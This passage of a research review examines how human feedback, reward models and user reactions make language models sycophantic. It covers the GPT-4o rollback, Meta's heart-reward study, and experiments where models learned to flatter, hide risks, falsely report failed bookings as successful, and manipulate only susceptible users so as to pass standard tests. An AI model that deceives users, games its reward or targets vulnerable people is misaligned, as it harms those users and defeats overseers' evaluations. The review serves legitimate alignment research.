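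The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation highest, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure is of little use for measuring sycophancy, since it comes from comparing a full paragraph with one curt sentence, and the team did not ask people to judge those pairs. The 45% figure is more informative but comes from only about 33 misconceptions, so chance alone would typically move it by about 9 points. The sycophantic answers also had an advantage. A model instructed to deceive wrote 4,096 of them for each misconception, and the team kept the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest. The paper describes no such selection for the corrections. This is a reasonable test of how a reward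 model scores very persuasive falsehoods, but the rates don't apply to ordinary answers.

Five crowdworkers then judged each pair of a sycophantic answer and an explained correction, making 1,330 judgements in total. They could not look anything up, and they had not stated the misconception themselves. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder. The paper shows the human rates only in a chart, by difficulty level, and gives no figures in the text to compare with the reward model's 45%.

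Sharma and colleagues point out that if people reliably preferred the truth, more human feedback would fix the reward model. The raters didn't, so at least some of the reward model's weakness on hard misconceptions is probably inherited from human raters. How much is uncertain, partly because Anthropic had trained that reward model on human judgements of helpfulness mixed with AI judgements of harmlessness. The selection step may also have favoured answers with flaws that reward models overrate and people don't. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are debatable, such as the claim that Weight Watchers is a sensible and long-standing programme, so a rater who rejected that correction may not have been fooled.

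### Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model

Sharma and colleagues found mixed results when they tested whether optimising against a reward model makes a policy more sycophantic, as it should if the reward model favours sycophancy overall. They measured whether a model shifted its feedback on a text to suit the user (feedback sycophancy), adopted a user's wrong answer (answer sycophancy), or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem (mimicry). Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 answers reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased. In another training run, with a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy increased while mimicry showed no clear trend.

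The team also added a request for truthful answers, and an assistant's promise to comply, to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. With this addition, the model consistently selected less sycophantic answers. It could therefore at least partly tell the answers apart, but gave truth too little weight without the request. That could be a flaw in the reward model, or it could accurately reflect the preferences of raters who cared less about truth when a user hadn't asked for it.

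For each misconception, the team told a model to argue for it, sampled 4,096 answers, and had different judges choose the best. An ideal judge, which always picks a truthful answer if there is one, still chose a sycophantic answer for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions because none of the answers were truthful. The Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic answer for about 75%. So a truthful answer existed for about three quarters of these misconceptions, and the reward model chose one in only about a third of those cases.

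### When agreement is appropriate

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. An AI grader first labels each claim a user makes, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Agreement counts as inappropriate only when the claim needed correcting. On 299 answers, the grader's verdict matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

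They applied the grader to three collections of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment contains judgements from people in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values. The agreeability gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

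| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable answer wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena differ only in how many pairs are tied. When one answer is more agreeable, raters in both datasets choose it about 59% of the time. These figures do not control for other qualities, and a more agreeable answer may also be better written. Sharma's regression did control for many qualities, but it did not check whether the user was right.

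Bhattacharjee and colleagues then split the comparisons by the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

They conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. That fits HH-RLHF, where the gap shrinks from about 15 points on valid claims to 3 on invalid moral ones, and Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer on invalid moral claims. But it fits Chatbot Arena badly, because the gap there is larger on invalid moral claims than on valid factual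 ones. The team reports only categories with more than 100 comparisons. With just over 100, chance would typically move a gap by about 7 points, which is too little to explain a gap of 23 points.

Chatbot Arena is also the collection in which people judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that this would produce more sycophantic labels, since a user who has described a quarrel with a friend has a reason to prefer the answer that takes their side. The comparison supports the conjecture but doesn't test it, because the collections also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. The effect of stakes was also inconsistent. As the consequences of the user's claim rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

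Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model could learn to favour agreement everywhere, even from labels that favour it only where it is appropriate. Suppose that 80% of users' claims are valid, and that raters choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time when the claim is valid and 30% of the time when it is invalid. Agreement then wins 62% of the time overall, and a reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones predicts that rate for both. On invalid claims it overstates the raters' preference for agreement by 32 percentage points, although the raters mostly judged well. A policy that learns from this reward to agree with mistakes is exploiting the reward model, even though every label is genuine.

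### Validation and vague advice

Many people ask chatbots for advice on problems that have no correct answer. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy in such cases as excessive protection of a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that people try to maintain in company. An answer can do this by validating the user's feelings, avoiding clear guidance, or accepting the user's framing without question. On general requests for advice, the 11 language models tested validated the user in 72% of answers on average, compared with 22% of answers from people online.

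They looked for a cause in preference data, using 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and 1,445 pairs of answers to requests for advice from three datasets.

| Behaviour | Advice: preferred answers | Advice: rejected answers | HH-RLHF: preferred answers | HH-RLHF: rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

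The differences between preferred and rejected answers in validation and indirectness are statistically significant, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference data rewards social sycophancy. But these differences are between 1 and 6 points, while the models validated users 50 points more often than people did. The preference labels could explain that gap only if training greatly amplified the differences. The models also accepted the user's framing 28 points more often than people did, which the labels could not easily explain because preferred and rejected answers hardly differed in this respect.

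The preferences also don't show why raters chose the answers they did. A rater may choose an indirect answer out of politeness or because it mentions more options. The audit did not assess whether validation was appropriate in each case. Its results fit those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues in direction and size.

### Agreement without human raters

Sycophancy can also come from an AI judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that sound desirable but seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They had Claude Opus write a scoring guide for each value without mentioning sycophancy. Under the social harmony guide, the judge was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one under a guide that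 emphasised the value and one under a guide that favoured its opposite.

After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to follow the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500. A model trained under a neutral guide agreed inappropriately on 37.9% of prompts, so emphasising a value added only about 2 points.

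The team had searched for values that would produce this effect, and when they tested judging on 20 random values, the effect went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can introduce sycophancy through a well-meant instruction, but not how often this happens. With an AI judge, the error is the difference between R-judge and R-human, or between R-judge and R* if people would have endorsed the same guide.

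Sycophancy can increase without further training. Many assistants store a profile of the user and add it to each conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 prompts written for invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the prompt raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference. Long conversations about a user's life raised the rate by about 2 points, even when they came from a different user, while equally long exchanges about science and mathematics lowered it slightly.

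The weights were the same with and without the profile, so the profile caused the increase. Earlier training presumably determined how strongly each model responded to it. A developer whose assistant flatters users therefore can't assume that the latest round of labels caused the flattery.

### People and reward models on the same pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of human and reward-model preferences. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time: extra length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote each altered answer to remove the feature, so both versions in each pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four public reward models, all trained on the same collection of comparisons, scored the same pairs.

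People slightly disliked the added features on average, but the reward models scored responses higher for having them. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half the pairs. Counting choices instead of probabilities can't explain this difference, because a reward model that had learned people's preferences would have chosen the response most people preferred.

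For flattery, however, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, roughly half the time. They still disagreed with the majority on a substantial share of individual pairs, so they matched people's overall rate better than their individual judgements. The test also covered a mild kind of sycophancy, in which the prompts expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, and the altered answers praised the user's insight. It is therefore weak evidence about support for factual mistakes.

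Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time. Some of this could arise because the judges made choices rather than giving probabilities, but if people are evenly divided on each pair, a judge that reflects their preferences should not favour either version so consistently. Replacing human raters with such judges could increase sycophancy even if the judges' instructions never mention it.

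Bharadwaj and colleagues also checked the labels in the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, the labels favored it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. The reward models may have turned this weak preference for jargon into a strong one. But in ordinary data, answers that use technical terms may also be more expert. If so, the labels favored expertise, and the reward models learned to reward the technical terms that came with it.

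### The taste for length

Length is easier to study than sycophancy because a program can measure it exactly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by readers' votes, and RLCD contains comparisons that a program generated.

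| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT raters had only a mild preference for longer answers, yet the trained policy wrote answers more than twice as long as before training. To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, the team sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands. That estimate is shaky because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, but with a stronger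 KL penalty, the share of the gain not due to length was still only 15%.

A reward model's scores can have a 0.72 correlation with length without exaggerating raters' 55.7% preference for longer answers, because the two numbers measure different things. A reward model that had learned only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time would match the raters' preference for length exactly, yet its scores would depend entirely on length. The WebGPT reward model, with an accuracy of 61.5%, was close to this. It may have given length about the right weight while missing most of the other things that raters cared about. A policy trained on such a reward has few ways to raise its score other than writing longer answers.

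There is also evidence that reward models exaggerate raters' preference for longer answers. Singhal and colleagues tracked reward models' confidence in each training comparison. The models never became confident about most comparisons. When they were confident, they usually scored the longer answer higher, and most of their confident mistakes came from scoring a longer answer higher when the label had rejected it. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy examples, where the longer answer won, dominated the training.

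They also removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. In RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. This remaining correlation did not simply reflect an overall preference for length in the labels, since balancing had removed that preference, but longer answers may also have been better in ways that the labels rewarded. In WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. In Stack, the balanced data led to a policy that gave shorter answers than before training, and AI judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time.

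The team then dropped the reward model and rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 56% of the time, close to the 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens, compared with 230 for the learned-reward policy. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave a win rate of 48%, so the AI judges were not just rewarding length. No people judged these policies, so the experiment can't show whether the longer answers would have fooled, bored or helped human raters.

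Newer work also finds that people mildly prefer longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the length bias in human labels is consistent but modest, and that length alone poorly predicts which answer people chose. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. Reward models have improved, but their scores still correlate with length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37, even for models trained to have no length bias.

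Some of the correlation between length and preference is legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more of what a reader needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods for removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. The shortened summaries in Stiennon's study remain one of the clearest cases of a reward model exaggerating raters' preference for length.

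Reward models copy raters' mild preference for longer answers, then exaggerate it where they have learned little else or where the policy writes longer answers than the raters judged. In WebGPT, the answers that raters compared averaged 169 tokens, while the trained policy's averaged 230. The raters' preference is an error only to the extent that longer answers are no better, and these audits did not check whether they are.

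### From labels to a trained policy

A weak preference in the labels can still have a large effect on a policy. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer wins about 59% of untied comparisons, a difference of about 0.35 in log-odds. If a reward model copied this preference exactly and training reached the ideal solution described earlier with β = 0.1, the odds of an agreeable answer would rise by a factor of exp(0.35 / 0.1), or about 33. A policy that agreed 10% of the time would then agree 79% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal solution, and other rewarded qualities compete with agreement. Still, Bhattacharjee and colleagues can't infer a weak effect on models from a weak preference among raters, and they acknowledge that they did not train a model on the labels they audited.

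Sharma and colleagues came closer, because the audited comparisons were part of the Claude 2 reward model's training data. But they did not train a second reward model without the bias, so they could not measure how much those labels contributed.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions, or protected the user's self-image. In all nine combinations of model and test, the sycophancy score before preference training was already at least 92% of the later score. Preference training then raised the score in four cases, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. One of the largest increases, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came from a later stage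 of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which involves no raters.

The labels in these models' preference data leaned towards sycophancy. Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with the user, and in all three models the preferred answers activated it more than the rejected ones did. Yet training on those comparisons reduced sycophancy about as often as it increased it. Auditing the labels therefore doesn't reliably predict which way training will change the policy, perhaps because each comparison rewards many qualities at once.

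This evidence doesn't fully rule out the raters' influence. Much of the material these models imitated before preference training came from larger commercial models, which had themselves learned from preferences, so raters' tastes may have entered that way. Yang and colleagues say they cannot trace this influence. The three models are also small and were trained with methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the results may not apply to systems heavily optimized against one.

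An audit can show that the raters of a particular dataset had a preference, and whether a reward model reproduces or overstates it. To show that the raters' preference made a model sycophantic, researchers would have to train the same policy twice, once on the original labels and once on labels without the preference, and keep everything else the same.

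## Models trained directly on users' reactions

Researchers at Meta have run a similar comparison on live traffic, with users' reactions instead of raters' labels. OpenAI also added users' reactions to ChatGPT's training in April 2025 and withdrew the resulting model within days.

### How a click differs from a paid judgement

Paid raters usually follow written instructions to compare answers to a stranger's question, whereas users react without instructions to answers to their own questions. A flattering answer is therefore judged by the person it flatters. Chandna and colleagues, who criticised the experiment on misleading human judges, treat user feedback as a separate case where the danger is already proven. The preference audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues fits that view, since Chatbot Arena's voters leaned towards agreement on invalid moral claims far more than paid crowdworkers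 did.

Users react before they know how things turn out. They also choose when to react, while a paid rater labels every pair they receive. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chat models on production data, reports that this choice distorts the signal, because users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and press it on the concrete answer that follows. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favours wordy answers over questions. Users also tend to press the button at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learns to favour flattery.

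A user who skips a clarifying question may have been quite happy with it. Clicks are therefore an imperfect record of approval, and the subtraction from the first section needs another step. If R-click is how often users really press the button and R-human is what they would say about each answer if someone asked, then on a common scale

R-train − R* = (R-train − R-click) + (R-click − R-human) + (R-human − R*).

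The brackets stand for errors in predicting clicks, for clicks that misrepresent approval, and for approval that the answer doesn't deserve.

Users react continuously to the current model's answers, so their clicks have the same benefits and limits as repeated rounds of paid labelling.

A model trained on users' reactions also has information about the person judging it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model normally has no information about the paid rater who will score it, so it can only learn tricks that work on the average rater. Users reveal a good deal in conversation, and many assistants also keep a profile of each user, so the model can learn different tricks for different people. The same can happen with paid raters who hold the conversations themselves, as the crowdworkers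 in the study by Bai and colleagues did.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. OpenAI began releasing an update to it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

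OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gave more detail about the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update included new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, among them an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

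Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward scores correction 1 point above agreement, while the user reward scores agreement 2 points above correction. If the user reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the combined reward favours agreement by 3w − 1. At w = 0.15, it favours correction by 0.55. Two changes each add 0.1 to w. Either change alone raises w to 0.25, which still favours correction by 0.25. Both together raise w to 0.35, which favours agreement by 0.05, even though neither reward has become less accurate.

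Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model while others kept the old one. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. Despite some testers' unease, the company launched the model because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

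The first post describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how OpenAI ordinarily shapes its models, while the second presents the reward based on this feedback as new in the update. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use of data OpenAI had been collecting for years. Both descriptions could be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback differently, but neither post explains the discrepancy.

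### Which failure it was

The A/B test is the best evidence that users preferred the new answers. OpenAI reported that real users reacted well to them, which they would have had no particular reason to do if the policy had only found errors in a model of users' clicks. This suggests rater exploitation, with users as the raters.

Reward-model exploitation may also have contributed. OpenAI published no figures, so nobody outside the company can compare the approval its training reward predicted with the approval users gave. OpenAI also didn't describe how it turned clicks into a reward. New answers have no clicks yet, so a network presumably predicts them. That network could have exaggerated users' mild preference for agreement, as reward models have exaggerated the preference for longer answers.

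The weakened main signal makes the case harder to classify, because a weighted sum of several rewards doesn't predict any one group's judgement. Part of the difference between R-train and R-human comes from the developer's choice of weights, and that part would remain even if every component were perfectly accurate. OpenAI hasn't published the weights or a comparison that removes one change at a time. It says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory does so broadly.

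The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are all similar to the new training signal. A model that pleases users for bad reasons should do well on all of them. The expert testers judged by a different standard, and their discomfort was the only warning OpenAI had before launch.

### Hearts as a reward at Meta

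Meta's researchers published much more about their own attempt in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They used the heart that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot, partly because users who gave hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. The team raised that share to 10% in a training set of a million messages, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the set to predict whether a message would get one.

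The researchers first tested the predictor on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had recorded in live tests in how often users reacted with a heart. But Meta had not optimised any of those versions for hearts, so the test couldn't show how accurate the predictor would remain once a policy was trained to raise its scores.

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. Users received one of the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Compared with the version trained without the heart reward, the version with a weight of 0.1 got 9.7% more hearts, and the version with a weight of 0.3 got 28% more.

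These are relative increases in a rare event. If the baseline was near the usual 0.1%, hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,280. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 50, so the effect is real, but it depends on the reactions of a tiny and possibly unusual minority of users.

The clearest change in the answers was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell most in the version that gave hearts the most weight. The predictor also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal.

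The heavily weighted version also began to end conversations for no reason, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant chat, so farewells and hearts occur together in the data, and the policy learned to produce the farewell without the pleasant chat. The policy was exploiting the predictor if users ignored these farewells. But if users gave them hearts out of habit or politeness, the prediction was right and the hearts were a poor measure of approval.

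So both failures probably occurred in the same model. The 28% rise shows that much of what the policy learned worked on real people, while the farewells seem to come from an error in the predictor or in the clicks. The experiment is less informative about sycophancy in the strict sense, because a model can be just as cheerful when it corrects a user's mistake as when it agrees with it.

### What people reward when no reward model is involved

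*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments that asked 2,405 people directly what they thought of sycophantic advice, without using a predictor. Cheng also led *ELEPHANT*, the study of validation and vague advice.

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute described on a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum. One of these experiments also varied whether the answer was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else on seven-point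 scales. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic answers, in points.

| | Imagined dispute, style varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
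| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People thus rated the advice that left them less willing to repair the relationship higher. Participants also apologised or admitted fault less often after sycophantic advice when they wrote letters to the other person in the dispute: 50% did so, compared with 75% after advice that disapproved of their actions.

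The differences in rated quality are moderate. If the live-chat groups were equal in size and the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of the other chatbot's about 59% of the time. The paid comparisons in HH-RLHF favor agreement to about the same degree.

For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict is a rough measure of R*. People's ratings departed from that verdict even though no reward model was involved, so human ratings alone can reward sycophancy.

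The participants also seem to have believed the advice as well as enjoyed it. Afterwards they were more convinced that they were right, and often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Telling people that an AI had written the answer lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence on their judgement.

The comparison was stark, however. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have preferred the first partly because they disliked being condemned, which a tactful correction would not do. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often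 took neutral answers as approval. Nobody independently judged who was in the right in the live chat, so some participants may have deserved the support they got.

The study also doesn't show that users are worse judges than paid raters, because no outsiders rated the same answers. The effect on rated quality was smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, though the live chat differed from the imagined disputes in too many ways for a fair comparison. After a single session, the participants, all in the United States, reported an intention to return, but nobody measured whether they did.

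### Learning which users to exploit

Cheng's chatbots were sycophantic because the researchers instructed them to be. Williams and colleagues used simulated users to test whether a model would learn such behaviour from feedback alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. In each round, the Llama model held new conversations, and the team then trained it on the results, treating the top sixteenth by rating as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs.

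In the first setting, users described a harmful habit and wanted encouragement. In the second, they were considering a risky action. In the third, they asked political questions that revealed their own views. In the fourth, they wanted to book a ticket through a tool that always failed, but they could not see the failure. Within a few rounds, the policy learned to encourage the habits, leave out the risks, agree with even extreme opinions, and claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned the same behaviors.

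In that experiment, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. The team then had only some of the users with harmful habits reward it, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% rewarded the bad behaviour, the policy learned to encourage those users' habits and to treat the others properly.

Suppose a harmful answer gains 3 rating points with a susceptible user and loses 3 with anyone else. If a policy can't tell users apart, giving this answer raises its average rating only when more than half of users are susceptible. But if only 2% of users are susceptible, and some trait appears in 90% of them and 1% of the others, then about 65% of users with the trait are susceptible. A policy that detects the trait can therefore raise its average rating by giving the harmful answer only to those users.

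In the main experiment, the profiles gave an obvious cue by describing susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, so Williams and colleagues also tested other setups. When the groups differed only in whether they liked red or blue, the policy learned to use this difference faster than it had learned to use the character descriptions. When half the users were susceptible and the opening messages gave no clue, the policy had to identify them during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

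Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model. The GPT-4o update was sycophantic to so many users that people noticed within days, so a sycophancy test would probably have caught it. A model that flattered only a small group could pass the same test.

The team tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by adding safety examples to the training data, but this had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the policy stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of making one, a behaviour the filter was worse at recognising.

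Whereas Gao and colleagues isolated reward-model error, this design isolates the user's error, because the simulated user's rating serves as both the training reward and the stand-in for human approval. Its weakness is that a language model playing a gullible person may reward things that no real person would. If so, some of what looks like exploitation of users would be exploitation of a faulty simulator.

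Williams and colleagues used simulated users, citing the cost and ethics of deploying such models to real people. They concede that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They argue that their conclusion requires only that a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback, which Cheng's results make more plausible. How quickly a real system would learn to target that minority is much less certain. The simulated users rated every answer, whereas only one Meta message in a thousand received a heart. But Meta's predictor read up to ten turns of conversation before each answer, so it had the information needed to learn which kinds of people reward which kinds of answer.

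### How developers use the signal now

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-ups. Han and colleagues recommend checking predicted hearts before a release, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. After a failed experiment, *CharacterFlywheel* stopped using predicted user reactions as a direct reward for reinforcement learning and now uses them only as extra scores when ranking sampled answers. This ranking still favours answers that the predictor overrates, though probably less strongly.

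When the *Science* study appeared, none of the companies whose models Cheng's team had tested commented on it directly, according to Fortune (2026).

Another approach is to look beyond users' first reactions. OpenAI said in its first post that it planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a system that predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods. A developer can then see which kind of behaviour the policy is exploiting and give that behaviour a negative weight.

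Measuring users' reactions over a longer period should help with advice that disappoints people later. It helps less if they never find out that the advice was bad, or if they return because they have come to depend on the chatbot. Cheng's participants were more willing to go back to the chatbot that misjudged their disputes, so rewarding a chatbot when users return could favour sycophancy too. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for optimising over long conversations improve. They tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to test this.

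## How the ability to mislead people changes with model size

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that trains policies of several sizes in the same way and measures how often people accept their wrong answers. Wen and colleagues used policies of only about 7 billion parameters, and Williams and colleagues used simulated users instead of people. The evidence on size is therefore indirect and comes from research on how well models change people's opinions, how readily they agree with users, and how hard their mistakes are to spot.

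Size probably affects rater exploitation in two opposing ways. If a is the share of answers that are correct, then

R-human − R* = (1 − a) × false positive rate − a × false negative rate,

where the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that raters reject. A larger model usually gives fewer wrong answers, but those answers may be more convincing. The table shows an invented case in which raters accept every correct answer.

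| | Smaller policy | Larger policy, mistakes equally visible | Larger policy, mistakes harder to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Answers that are wrong and approved | 12% | 4.5% | 10.5% |

In the last column, a wrong answer is more than twice as likely to fool a rater, but raters approve fewer wrong answers overall. The share of wrong answers they approve would exceed the smaller policy's 12% only if the false positive rate rose above 80%. However, people also give larger models harder questions, which raises the share of wrong answers again.

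### Persuasion and model size

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, compared 24 language models. They gave the open models the same basic training in following instructions to make size the main difference between them. The models wrote 720 short messages on ten American political issues for an experiment with almost 26,000 participants. A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Each doubling of the parameter count added about 0.9 points (1.26 points per one-unit increase in its natural logarithm).

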